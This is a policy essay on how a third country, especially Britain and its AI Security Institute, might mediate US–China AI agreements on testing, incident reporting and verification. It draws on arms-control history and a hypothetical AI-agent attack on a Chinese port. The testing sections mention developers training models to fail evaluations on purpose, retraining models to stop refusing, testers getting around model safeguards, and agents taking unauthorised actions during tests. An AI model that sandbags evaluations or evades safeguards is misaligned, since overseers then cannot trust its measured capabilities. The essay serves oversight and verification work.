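The treaty became possible when the negotiators stopped trying to cover tests they could not agree how to verify. An American government paper in the LBJ Presidential Library's *Comprehensive Test Ban* (2025) attributes the failure of a full ban in 1963 to that dispute. Each country could verify the remaining tests with its own instruments outside the other's territory, so nobody had to admit inspectors and Khrushchev did not have to reveal how weak he was.

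Without a ban on underground tests, the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 of them over the next three decades, about one a week. Richards and Zavales also conclude that the technical doubts about monitoring were exaggerated. By the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as Washington had wanted in 1963, even though nobody had built the network proposed in 1958. Richards and Zavales estimate that monitoring would have been about ten times better with that network.

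Outsiders had the most influence when they offered something the superpowers could use, such as Penney's network or Myrdal's list of stations, and when they kept asking after a refusal. They could not make Khrushchev accept inspectors or persuade Kennedy to do without them.

In AI, the closest match to an atmospheric test is something other countries can see, such as the release of a model's weights or an AI agent breaking into a foreign network. Automated research inside a data centre is more like an underground test. A first agreement could cover the visible events while engineers worked on ways to check the hidden ones. The history of the test ban suggests that this work should continue after the signing, because governments were slow to return to underground tests, which they had left out. They did not finish the text of a comprehensive treaty until 1996, and it has still not entered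 into force.

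## When does a mediator help, and what could one do on AI?

A mediator helps most when two governments would both accept some deal but cannot find it because each misjudges the other. It helps much less when they know what deal they want but each doubts the other would keep it. On AI, a third country would probably be most useful for testing models and investigating incidents, because this work can produce evidence that Washington and Beijing can check for themselves.

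### What mediators do, and when

The political scientists I. William Zartman and Saadia Touval divide a mediator's work into three roles. A communicator carries messages and keeps the two sides talking, a formulator proposes terms, and a manipulator uses rewards and threats to make agreement more attractive than refusal. Carter played all three at Camp David, where he presented drafts and could offer American aid. A middle power could play the first two roles on AI, but it has little to offer or threaten that would move the United States or China.

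Zartman argues that timing matters too, because rivals settle when they reach a "mutually hurting stalemate", in which both find the conflict painful, neither expects to win by continuing, and both can see a possible way out. The AI race is not in that state, because American officials think they are ahead and Chinese companies are close enough to hope to catch up. The theory therefore gives little reason to expect a deal on limits soon. An accident with an AI agent is different, because neither government gains from confusion about who caused it. The weakness of Zartman's theory is that observers often recognise the right moment only after the deal is signed.

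Mediation is also better suited to some obstacles than others. *Mediation, Military and Money* (Rohner, 2022), a review of research on ending wars, treats it mainly as a remedy for poor information. Suppose sides A and B dispute something worth R, and conflict would cost them c_A and c_B. A estimates its chance of winning at p_A, and B estimates A's chance at p_B. No peaceful split can satisfy both if p_A − p_B > (c_A + c_B)/R.

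For example, let the stake be 100 and the cost of conflict 8 for each side. If A thinks it would win 60% of the time, it will not accept less than 52. If B thinks A would win only 40% of the time, it will not give more than 48. If a mediator's evidence moved both estimates to 50%, both sides would accept any split that gave A between 42 and 58.

Better information does not solve the commitment problem. Rohner's remedy is a security guarantee, usually backed by soldiers. No middle power can guarantee that the United States or China would keep a promise after gaining a decisive lead in AI. At most, a middle power could help expose a breach early.

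### The record in international crises

Third parties mediated 30% of international crises between 1918 and 1996, according to a count cited by Fey and Ramsay. The study behind that count, *Mediating International Crises* (Wilkenfeld, Asal and colleagues, 2003), found that mediated crises were more likely to end in compromise. In the same project's experiments with human subjects, mediation also shortened the crises.

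Beardsley, Quinn and colleagues compared styles of mediation in *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes* (2006), using data on crises from 1918 to 2001. Manipulation was the most effective style for producing formal agreements and calming the immediate crisis. Facilitation, roughly the communicator's role, was the most effective for reducing tension over the long term. They advised mediators to combine the styles.

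Beardsley (2008) suggests in *Agreement without peace?* that mediated deals might not last because a mediator can create artificial incentives to sign. The agreement then weakens as the mediator's influence fades and the two sides' demands change. For instance, if a third country paid for a joint US–China testing centre, both governments might take part only until the money ran out.

Later work disputed how to read the data. Ruhe (2018), in *Quantifying Change Over Time*, pointed out that a higher failure rate in later years does not mean that fewer agreements survive overall. Suppose 2% of surviving mediated settlements fail in each of the first three years and 7% in each year after that, while the figures for unmediated ones are 8% and 5%. The mediated settlements fail faster from the fourth year on, but 57% of them survive ten years, compared with 54% of the unmediated ones, because so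 few failed at the start.

*Sticks and carrots for peace* (Ruhe and Volg, 2021) re-examined the evidence and found that crises settled with heavy-handed mediation stayed settled more often than unmediated ones, although the difference faded after several years. Lighter mediation made no measurable difference to stability. *Clarifying the mediation dilemma* (Beardsley, 2021) accepted that lighter mediation did less for stability than the original analysis had suggested, but defended almost all of that analysis's other conclusions. These findings are discouraging for middle powers, most of which could offer only light mediation on AI.

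These comparisons are also hard to interpret because mediators do not enter conflicts at random. *Politics by Means Other than War* (Beardsley, 2006) cites Camp David as a success that people credit too readily to the mediator. Egypt and Israel had fought five wars and learned how damaging they were, and the Egyptian president had already visited Jerusalem, so peace was within reach before Carter invited anyone. The civil war in Congo from 1998 to 2002 is the opposite case. Several mediators failed there, but almost any mediator would have, because seven states and several rebel groups were involved. After adjusting for this kind of selection, Beardsley still found that mediation helped, especially when well-resourced mediators used every tactic they had and the parties were not just stalling. Rohner's review is more cautious and concludes that researchers have struggled to establish any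 causal effect.

AI incidents may also differ from the crises in which mediation has worked. *From Crisis Management to Conflict Resolution in Mediated International Crises* (Wilkenfeld and Quinn, 2019) examines "gray zone" crises, which begin with an act whose author or purpose is unclear. Many of these involve proxies, groups that fight on a state's behalf. In the paper's preliminary figures for 1990 to 2015, the likelihood of a formal agreement was 35% without proxies and 13% with them. Like a proxy's, an AI agent's link to a government may be hard to prove, but the agent has no demands of its own for a mediator to satisfy.

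Wilkenfeld and Quinn also report that the cyber-conflict scholars Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness argue that mediation is badly suited to cyber incidents, partly because a state that chooses a cyberattack is already showing restraint. Their argument is a good reason to doubt that a mediator could negotiate an end to Chinese and American hacking. It applies less to an accident, where the main task is to find out what happened.

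### Why the neutral country may not be believed

*Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003) shows that neutrality can make a mediator less believable, though people usually assume that a mediator should be neutral.

In 1982, after Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to warn Argentina's leader, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." The warning was true, but Haig sympathised with Britain and would have had reason to give it even if it were false. In 1999, Russia told the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic, to take the threat of a NATO ground invasion seriously, and he soon accepted NATO's terms. Kydd argues that Milosevic believed the Russians because they were on his side, although some historians doubt that they still were.

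A neutral mediator that only wants peace has the same problem as Haig. It wants each side to make concessions, so it has a reason to tell each that the other is ready to fight, whether or not that is true.

In Kydd's model, side 1 holds 60% of something that side 2 wants, and side 1 would expect to win 40% of it in a conflict. Side 1 does not know how bad side 2 would find fighting. The mediator has a hint about this that is right 60% of the time. Side 1 then proposes a split.

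Suppose the hint is that side 2 would probably back down. With Kydd's illustrative values, if the mediator reports this honestly, side 1 keeps 50% and the chance of conflict is 20%. If the mediator lies and says that side 2 will probably fight, side 1 keeps only 42% and the chance of conflict drops to about 3%. A neutral peacemaker would therefore lie. Side 1 can work this out, so it ignores the mediator.

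The mediator has to care about side 1's share to be believed. If conflict would harm the mediator as much as it would harm side 1, the mediator will tell the truth only if it values that share 78% to 138% as much as side 1 does. Above 138%, it would urge side 1 to stand firm even when side 2 was likely to fight.

Burcu Savun tested the idea in 2008 on mediation in international conflicts since 1945. *Bias and balance in civil war mediation* explains that Savun distinguished absolute bias, a mediator's leaning towards one side considered on its own, from relative bias, which compares the mediator's ties with both sides. A country close to both Washington and Beijing would have high absolute bias but little relative bias. Savun found that mediators did better when they were biased and when they knew more about the two sides, which supports Kydd.

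Kydd also cites Christopher Gelpi's study of crises between 1918 and 1988, in which a state that challenged the status quo did worse when it was allied to the mediator. This suggests that a mediator tends to win concessions from its own ally. An American ally trying to broker an AI deal might therefore find it easier to persuade Washington to give something up than to persuade Beijing, much as Macmillan had more influence on Kennedy than on Khrushchev.

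The theory covers only a mediator's claim that the other side is willing to fight, but similar reasoning applies to AI incidents. A third country that wanted calm would tell Beijing that a break-in was an accident even if it privately believed otherwise, so Beijing would have little reason to believe it. But Beijing could check evidence for itself. If the third country handed over records of the intruder's activity and showed how it had interpreted them, Chinese engineers could repeat the analysis, and the third country's motives would matter much less.

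Good mediators are rare, according to Kydd, because a country usually learns about one side by being close to it, and that closeness makes the other side distrust it. Fey and Ramsay also note that a mediator often knows nothing the two sides do not already know. They cite Robert Gates's American mission to India and Pakistan during the two countries' 1990 crisis as an exception, when outside intelligence was useful. The equivalent on AI would be a country whose own experts could examine models and attacks.

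### Six jobs on AI

A third country could take on at least six jobs in US–China talks on AI. They need very different amounts of access.

| Job | Access needed | Skill needed | Why the two powers might do it themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting talks | An invitation that both accept | Security, interpreting | Their leaders and trade teams already meet often |
| Relaying warnings | A contact on duty in each capital | Round-the-clock staff who understand technical reports | A direct line is faster and more private |
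| Keeping definitions | Each side's view of sample incidents | Engineers and lawyers fluent in both languages | Each wants to decide what it must report |
| Testing models | Model weights, or controlled use of the model | Experts in hacking, biology and model testing | Test tasks and results could leak |
| Drafting text | Each delegation's private objections | Technical drafting in both languages | They wrote nearly identical texts in September |
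| Checking compliance | Data centres, chip records, training records | Hardware engineers, inspectors | Neither wants foreigners in its data centres |

A third country would add the least at present by hosting or drafting. The two governments have plenty of places to meet, and their September texts suggest that they can write a vague agreement without help. Outside drafting would become more useful once they tried to write a precise agreement, because each government could reject the third country's wording without rejecting the other's proposal.

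It would make sense for a third country to relay a warning if Beijing had left the direct line unanswered, as it did after the 2001 collision near Hainan. Whether the third country got through would depend on the reason for the silence. If China was refusing to talk to Washington as a protest, a Chinese official could still take a call from another government. If officials were waiting for the leadership to settle its position, they would probably keep the third country waiting too. Relaying a message also gives someone else a chance to paraphrase it badly, so the third country should pass on the original text with any translation.

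Helping the two governments define which AI incidents to report is a more promising job for a mediator, and it requires almost no secrets. A third country could write up 50 hypothetical incidents and ask officials in each capital, separately, which ones they would report. If the two sides agreed on 38, the other 12 would show where the definition was unclear. The officials could then discuss those cases instead of arguing about what "serious" means. The Brookings–Tsinghua experts could also do this, but a government could get answers from serving officials more easily.

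### Testing without giving the test away

A common set of tests would let the United States and China agree on which models are dangerous. To stop laboratories from training on the tests, each country could give 250 secret hacking tasks to a third country. The third country would run models from both countries on all 500 tasks and report only whether each model exceeded an agreed danger threshold.

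This would be easy with open-weight models, because the testers could download them and keep the tasks on their own computers. It is harder with a model that runs only on an American company's servers. If the testers sent their tasks to the company, its staff could read them, including the Chinese tasks. If the company sent its weights to the testers, one break-in could leak a model that was very expensive to build.

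A cluster of computers cut off from the internet might solve this. The company would load the weights, the testers would load the tasks, and only the score would come out. Both would inspect the equipment beforehand and watch the storage being wiped afterwards. The testers would have to do more than chat with the model: they would need to give it tools, let it work for hours and perhaps retrain it slightly so that it stopped refusing dangerous requests, since a thief or a careless user might do the same.

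The company could also publish a hash of the model, a short fingerprint calculated from all its parameters. Changing even one parameter would change the fingerprint, so inspectors could later confirm that the model in use was the one the testers had examined. But companies update their models often, and the fingerprint would not show whether a change was important.

Scores are also uncertain. Suppose the danger threshold is a 60% success rate and a model's true rate is 55%. If the tasks are independent, a 100-task test would wrongly place the model at or above the threshold about 18% of the time, and a 500-task test about 1% of the time. A larger test would not prevent cheating, though. A developer could train its model to fail on purpose, or submit 20 versions to find one that scores just below the threshold. The testers would have to limit attempts and look for suspicious patterns, such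 as a model that solves hard tasks but fails easy ones.

China would learn more than the United States from a third-party test of both countries' models. American testers can already examine the leading Chinese models because the weights are public, while China cannot get Mythos. American officials might reasonably ask for something in return, such as tests of Chinese models before release.

### Checking a promise

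An outside monitor can easily check notice of an open-weight release, but to check a limit on training, it has to know what happened inside a data centre.

A monitor could check a developer's training records by rerunning small parts of the training. The developer would save a copy of the model at regular intervals and give the monitor a hash of each copy. The monitor would then choose some intervals at random, repeat the recorded training from the saved copy at the start of each one, and see whether it produced the next copy. If the training had 1,000 equal intervals, repeating ten of them would take 1% of the original computation. If the developer had falsified the records for a fifth of the intervals, ten random checks would have an 89% chance of catching at least one.

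The monitor would have to do this on the developer's premises because the saved copies are as valuable as the finished model. Engineers would also have to allow for tiny differences in how chips do arithmetic. The method covers only training that the developer has declared, so to look for secret training, the monitor would need chip sales records, electricity data and the right to visit buildings.

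The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites without a neutral monitor, partly because each trusted its own inspectors most. For AI, inspectors from a third country might be more acceptable, since an American engineer in a Chinese data centre could learn things that would help American companies. But a monitor with access to both countries' secrets would be an attractive target for spies. Sweden was neutral during the test-ban talks, yet one of its air force colonels, Stig Wennerström, was spying for the Soviet Union. A monitor could also only report a breach, not punish it.

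### Thirty hours at a Chinese port

A crisis would test several of these jobs at once. Suppose an AI agent of unknown origin disrupts a port in Ningbo. Suppose also that the incident channel exists and that a third country with good investigators has offered to help both governments. The details and numbers are invented. The last column gives Chinese officials' estimate of the chance that Washington ordered the attack.

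| Hour | What happens | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cranes stop at a container terminal | None yet |
| 2 | Engineers find an AI agent giving orders from rented servers in Virginia | 30% |
| 3 | Washington writes on the direct line that it ordered no attack; nobody answers | 30% |
| 6 | China's transport ministry asks the third country for help | 30% |
| 9 | The ministry sends the agent's activity records | 30% |
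| 12 | The investigators report that the agent seems to run on an American model | 46% |
| 18 | They correct this: a criminal gang is using an altered Chinese open-weight model | 8% to 15% |
| 24 | Leaders in Beijing decide whether to retaliate | 8% to 15% |
| 30 | The Chinese duty officer gets permission to answer Washington | 8% to 15% |

At hour 3, the Chinese duty officer has read the American message but may not reply until the leadership has a position. The transport ministry can approach the third country sooner because asking for technical help does not require China to take a view on Washington's guilt.

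The request is still delayed by three hours because the port's records list every cargo, including some for the Chinese navy, and officials argue about what a foreign government may see. If the two countries had agreed in advance on a standard format that automatically removed cargo details, the ministry could have sent the file within minutes.

The investigators then try to identify the model. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word, so anyone with its weights can calculate how likely it was to write the notes the agent left behind. For models with private weights, the investigators can compare only style. At hour 12, none of the open models they have tried fits well, and the style looks American. Beijing is pressing them for an answer, so they report this.

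This is a mistake, because developers often train models on text that other models have written, so a Chinese model can sound like an American one. But Chinese officials do not know that yet. They think an American style would appear in 60% of attacks that Washington had ordered and in 30% of other incidents. If they assume that Washington ordered 30 of every 100 such incidents, they expect to see the style in 18 of those 30 and in 21 of the other 70. Seeing it therefore raises their estimate that Washington ordered the attack from 30% to 18 in 39, or 46%.

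By hour 18, the third country's police have used an existing arrangement with the FBI to get customer records from the hosting company in Virginia. Somebody paid for the servers with a stolen card and used the same account to send a ransom demand, which the port's spam filter blocked. The investigators also find that an altered version of a Chinese open-weight model is a much better match for the agent's notes.

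Chinese officials think they would see this evidence in 10% of ordered attacks, since a government could pose as a gang, and in 50% of other incidents. If they throw out the first report, their estimate of the probability that this was an ordered attack falls to 8%. If they keep counting the report as evidence, the estimate falls only to 15%, so the correction does not fully undo the error.

Beijing can check some of this itself. Its engineers can download the same open-weight model and repeat the calculation. They cannot check the hosting company's records so easily, and a suspicious official might wonder whether the FBI had invented them. The ransom demand is easier to verify because the port has its own copy.

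Chinese investigators could probably have identified the model on their own, but they lacked quick access to records in Virginia. Without the third country, they would have had to wait at least until somebody answered the American message at hour 30. By then the leaders would have met. Without the investigators' report, a leadership that retaliates when its suspicion is above 25% would have struck at hour 24.

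But if the leaders had met at hour 14, the third country might have caused the retaliation. A leadership that acts only when its estimate exceeds 40% would have held back at its original 30%, but the mistaken report had raised the estimate to 46%. The investigators would have done better to share only what they had confirmed, such as the location of the servers, and to wait for a second team to check any claim about who was responsible. Waiting is also risky, because if the third country is an American ally, Chinese officials may take its silence as an attempt to protect Washington.

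Most governments are careful when they do not know who attacked them. In Wilkenfeld and Quinn's data, only 9 of 34 cases that began with an ambiguous act escalated to violence in the main response. Ningbo might well have ended peacefully without help. If the Chinese duty officer had been allowed to answer at hour 3, Washington could have got the hosting company's records and sent them directly to Beijing, perhaps before the third country received its first file. Beijing might then have wanted the third country only to confirm that the records were genuine.

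## Could the United Kingdom be the broker?

Britain could probably help the United States and China agree on how to test AI models and which incidents to report, but it is poorly placed to carry warnings between them or inspect their data centres. It has one of the best government teams for testing AI, but the team relies on American companies for access to the most capable models, and Britain is one of America's closest military and intelligence allies.

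### Bletchley

Britain's claim to the role goes back to November 2023, when Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. He invited China despite objections from within his party. China, the United States, Britain, the EU and 25 other countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories promised to cooperate but accepted no specific duties.

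Singer argued in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* (2024) that Britain had served as a bridge between Washington and Beijing. His evidence is that both signed the declaration at the Bletchley summit, and that Chinese leaders were still praising the summit a year later. This shows that Britain could get both countries to endorse a general text, but not that it changed what either was willing to do. When Biden and Xi met two weeks after the summit, they agreed to hold talks on AI, but their officials must already have been preparing for that meeting before Bletchley.

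The summit's second day is less encouraging for Britain as a broker. A smaller group of governments and AI companies, which did not include China, agreed that states should help test new models before release. China was also outside the network of AI safety institutes that governments launched in 2024. Britain had included China in the declaration but not in the work on testing, which is now the most useful thing Britain has to offer.

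### What AISI can do

The AI Security Institute (AISI) grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Sunak how fast AI was improving. "The pace of development was surprising even to them," he recalled in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute has continued through two changes of prime minister and describes itself as the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security.

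AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of tests. The models' success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from about 10% in early 2024 to about 50% in late 2025. The testers also found a way around the safeguards of every system they tried.

In 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of the Anthropic model that Chinese organisations could not get. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that the model did better with more computing power, so AISI expected further gains. The testers had given it explicit instructions and access to its targets, so the result measures what an attacker could do with Mythos, not what it would do by itself. Ministers then wrote to British companies, urging their boards to prioritise cybersecurity.

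AISI can also download the leading Chinese models, so it has examined models from both countries that are strong at hacking, a rare advantage for a third country. But it carried out its July assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 jointly with CAISI, the American government's testing body. To a Chinese official, that probably looked like two allies publishing the weaknesses of a Chinese product.

China could check the methods of the AI Security Institute (AISI) without trusting its motives. AISI publishes Inspect, the software it uses to run tests, and released more of its research code in June 2026. AISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory could each use Inspect to run the same 200 public tasks on the same open-weight model. If the model's true success rate was 60%, the two scores would differ by more than ten percentage points by chance in fewer than one in 20 comparisons. A bigger difference would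 suggest that the teams had given the model different tools, instructions or time, and their engineers could look for the cause. Neither side would have to reveal a secret task or a private model.

### From safety to security

At the February 2025 AI summit in Paris, about a hundred countries, including China, backed a joint statement calling for better coordination of AI governance, according to Agence Europe's *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress*. Britain and the United States refused to sign, which showed how far Britain had moved from its position at Bletchley.

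The British government said the statement was too vague about global governance and did not deal properly with national security. This criticism had some merit, and Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, also told Computer Weekly that the text failed to build on the safety commitments of earlier summits. But Britain had still joined the United States in rejecting a text that China accepted.

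Three days after the summit ended, the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). It wanted the institute to focus on risks such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and to leave bias and free speech to others. The change has little effect on how well AISI can test models. The narrower remit might suit talks with China, because Chinese censorship rules would prevent progress on free speech. But the new name and closer work with British security agencies make AISI look less like a scientific body that both sides could share.

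Britain has also been building ties with middle powers. The AI Security Institute announced a closer partnership with its Australian counterpart in May 2026 and a joint statement with Germany in June. Both countries are American allies. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) argues that common technical standards within Britain's existing alliances are the obvious place to start, and stresses that this would not displace the relationship with the United States. That may be good advice for buying software, but following it would not bring Britain closer to China.

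Britain stayed out of an initiative on global AI rules that Finland and Norway started. More than 20 countries, including Canada and Germany, had joined by late September. The initiative's declaration calls for AI to remain under human control, as Wingate reported in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* (2026). Two months later, the British prime minister made almost the same demand.

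### Burnham's offer

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. On the eve of the UN General Assembly in September, he told reporters that Britain could be an "honest broker" on AI because of AISI's expertise and the country's relations with the United States, China and the EU (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). In his speech to the Assembly, he promised to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI.

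He also told the Assembly, "We are America's closest ally" (quoted in Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*). An ally can be an effective mediator because it may be able to win concessions from its friend, but the two claims are hard to make to Beijing in the same speech.

On November 30, Burnham gave more detail to the Liaison Committee, the senior MPs who question the prime minister. He warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. AISI had briefed him on the growing risks in a letter, which he asked it to publish that afternoon. Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" built on four guardrails, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

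Each guardrail has some counterpart in what Washington and Beijing have already discussed:

| Burnham's guardrail | Closest US–China counterpart | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in | Statements by Bessent and Xi about human control | A test that a system could fail |
| Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly | The incident channel | A definition of an incident and a deadline |
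| Independent experts can check how developers manage risks | Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods | A right for outsiders to check anything |
| AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Bessent's aim of keeping models from non-state actors | Agreement on open weights |

The third guardrail requires the most, because exchanging methods would not let anyone outside a company examine its models. The first is broad enough for almost any government to accept. Singer notes that Chinese law requires AI-generated content to reflect the state's socialist values, so Chinese and British regulators could agree that AI should do "what we want" while wanting opposite things. The compact would be clearer if it required operators to be able to stop an AI agent within a set time, since engineers could test that.

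AISI is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They will be a better guide to the plan than the guardrails, because people can raise specific, useful disagreements about a technical standard.

### A different G20 from Gordon Brown's

Burnham has a model for his presidency in Gordon Brown, who chaired the G20 in 2009 after the financial crash and brought the big economies together behind stronger financial regulation. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026) describes this precedent in its summary of a Politico analysis. At Brown's summit in London, leaders agreed to give the International Monetary Fund far more money and created the Financial Stability Board, which still coordinates financial rules.

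Brown had advantages that Burnham lacks. Every large economy was already suffering from the crash, so no government thought it could gain by waiting. The American president, Barack Obama, wanted an agreement. Today American officials believe their country is ahead on AI and fear that rules would help China catch up. One of Brown's main results was also a new international body, and the White House has been trying to prevent one for AI. In September, an American official said Washington would press G20 members not to set up new bodies to oversee the technology (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*).

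The long gap between summits is also a problem. The leaders will meet in Manchester on November 27 and 28, 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). That is more than 11 months after the Miami summit. If the hacking ability of AI models doubles every four months, as McGuire estimates, it will increase about sevenfold between the two summits. A definition of a dangerous model written this winter could be out of date before anyone signs it, so a procedure for updating the compact's thresholds is more important than the initial thresholds.

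G20 members also decide by consensus, so an agreement that suited both the US and China could still fail if a third government objected. A broker between two countries does not normally have that problem. Burnham has combined writing principles for the whole G20 with helping two rivals deal with each other, and these projects could easily interfere with each other.

### The American and Chinese positions

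Neither Washington nor Beijing is known to have accepted Burnham's offer. A few hours before Burnham's UN speech, Trump told the same assembly that Washington would have nothing to do with any "globalist scheme of control" over AI. He was not replying to Burnham, but he seems unlikely to accept a single set of global standards without at least a change of wording.

The G20's technology ministers had taken a similar position three weeks earlier in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. Their statement calls on members to develop their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty" in governing new technologies. Its six sections cover subjects from copyright to supply chains, and the word "safety" appears only once, in a sentence about comparing test data for trade. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) presents the statement as an American success.

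The statement does leave Britain some room. It allows for "engagement in international discussions" and encourages members to "advance measurement science for AI", which is a fair description of AISI's work. Because AISI already exists, offering its tests to other countries would not create the kind of new body that Washington opposes. Britain would be more likely to win American support if it presented the compact as a shared way to measure AI rather than as a global code.

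Trump objects more to worldwide rules than to deals with China. Three days after his UN speech, he and Xi agreed on their own dialogue and incident channel. That agreement also weakens Burnham's case, because the two countries reached it without a broker.

China's stated aims are closer to Burnham's. Beijing has long wanted worldwide governance of AI, and it presented the new dialogue as a contribution to that. Britain, an American ally, would therefore be making a proposal that China may like better than the United States does. Chinese enthusiasm could hurt the plan by giving American critics an easy reason to oppose it. Burnham seems to understand some of the difficulty, as he told The Economist that designing controls both countries could accept would not be easy, according to Sputnik's *媒体：2027年G20峰会主题将是制定人工智能全球标准* (2026).

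### What Beijing sees

Chinese officials have many reasons to doubt that Britain is impartial. Britain and the United States have shared intercepted communications since the 1940s, and their intelligence agencies work together more closely than those of almost any other two countries. In March 2024, Britain blamed hackers linked to the Chinese state for breaking into its Electoral Commission. Singer lists human rights, Chinese investment in British infrastructure and Chinese influence operations in Britain among the disputes that the British and Chinese governments were unlikely to settle.

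Burnham's trip to New York mixed the two roles. On the day of his UN speech, his office issued a press release covering both his AI diplomacy and the firing of an American torpedo from a British-built undersea drone (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA*, 2026). The speech announced an AI defence partnership with the United States, according to Stan's *'Rise to this moment'* (2026). Both are ordinary steps for a military ally, but China could reasonably ask whether the British experts who examined its systems would also be helping to build American weapons.

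This matters most when a task requires China to hand over private information. In the hypothetical attack on Ningbo, Chinese officials argued for three hours about whether to send port records to a foreign government, because the records listed cargo for the navy. They would argue for longer if the records were going to Britain, because they would assume that Washington might see them. A format that left out the cargo details would help, but Chinese engineers would have to write the software to remove them.

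### Borrowed access

Britain also depends on the United States for the models it would test. When the US government barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, Lord Markham told the House of Lords that the order showed how far decisions made overseas could determine access to the technology, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is American.

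AISI relies on the companies' cooperation too. According to the British radio station Gaydio, the Financial Times reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to AISI before release. British officials have since told developers they expect full visibility of new models, and have threatened to legislate if they do not get it. A law could require a company to let AISI test any model it sold in Britain, though the company could respond by selling the model elsewhere first.

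Darren Jones, a former Cabinet minister, thinks AISI's special access to American models is partly why the British government wants to stay aligned with Washington. If he is right, Britain has a reason not to annoy the United States, and Chinese officials can see that.

Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 40% chance that an American model is dangerous. If AISI were right 95% of the time and they trusted it, a clean result would reduce their estimate to about 3%. If they instead suspected that AISI would clear a dangerous American model 30% of the time to protect its access, the same result would reduce their estimate only to 17%.

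Suspicion would weaken a warning from AISI much less. The warning would raise Beijing's estimate to 93% if Beijing trusted AISI fully and to 90% if it suspected AISI of protecting the Americans. Beijing would believe bad news about an American model from an American ally, because the ally would have little reason to invent it. Britain could build some credibility by publishing such findings promptly, even when they embarrassed a company whose cooperation it needed.

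Britain's incentive to align with Washington may grow. At the G7 summit in June, Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for an American-led coalition on AI and Canada supported the idea, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. Joining would probably make Britain's access more secure, but it would also make it very hard for Burnham to keep calling Britain an honest broker.

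### Unsettled rules at home

Burnham is asking other countries for safeguards that Britain does not have in law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government plans to seek an international agreement before it introduces an AI bill. This makes some sense because most of the companies a British law would need to bind are American. But China's state broadcaster told Washington to restrain its own companies before asking China to restrict anything, and a Chinese negotiator could say the same to London.

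Ministers have not always been clear about what British law already does. In the autumn, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said Britain had effectively banned superintelligence because it lacked the necessary data centres and energy, and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026), Breese put the claim to lawyers, and John Buyers of the law firm CMS said Narayan was overstating the position. A developer who trained a model on unlicensed material could be sued by the owners, but would probably not be committing a crime.

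Copyright law also does not address most of the problem. In its case against the developer Stability AI, Getty Images dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. A superintelligent model trained in Texas or Hangzhou would be as dangerous to British hospitals as one trained in Britain, and Narayan's supposed ban would not apply to it.

After the Hugging Face break-in, a parliamentary committee asked the government, in a letter published on the UK Parliament website, whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough and what companies had to report after such an incident. Burnham's cybersecurity bill would help a little by requiring essential services, data centres and IT providers to report serious attacks within 24 hours, compared with the 83 days OpenAI took in Australia. But the duty would fall on organisations that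 suffer attacks, so a developer whose agent had broken into somebody else's network might still not have to report it.

The government has at least given the subject money and attention. The autumn budget set aside another £500 million for a package that includes testing frontier models, and Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. According to Enikos, he admits that he initially needed persuading to give AI its own Cabinet minister. He changed his mind in four months, which may help him persuade other leaders, but they will also wonder whether British policy will change again, given that the country has had three prime ministers since Bletchley.

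### The jobs Britain could do

Britain's suitability varies a great deal between the jobs that a third country could take on:

| Job | How suitable Britain is | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping definitions | Good | It needs engineers and lawyers but few secrets |
| Testing open-weight models | Good | AISI does this already, and China can repeat the tests |
| Testing private models | Fair | American companies can refuse, and China may distrust a clean result |
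| Drafting text | Fair | The G20 chair has to draft anyway, but Washington dislikes global rules |
| Hosting talks | Fair | Both leaders can meet in Manchester, but they already meet often |
| Relaying warnings | Poor | China would expect Washington to see anything it told London |
| Checking compliance | Poor | China is unlikely to admit an American ally's inspectors |

Britain could sensibly start with definitions, by asking officials in Washington and Beijing which incidents they would report. It could offer a real example of its own, the unauthorised actions that AI agents took against real people during AISI's security tests. If Britain set out what happened, when it noticed and whom it should have told, the other two governments could discuss a real case without having to confess to anything. Their answers would also help the officials setting up the incident channel.

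For testing, Britain would need a Chinese partner more than a treaty. AISI could run the comparison of open-weight models with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, publish both sets of results and let each side explain any difference. US officials might worry that the exchange would teach Chinese engineers something useful. Singer thinks Britain has enough expertise to judge that risk, and in this case the tasks, the software and the model would already be public. If the results matched, the two institutes could move on to secret tasks, though each would have to trust the other not to share them with its country's AI companies.

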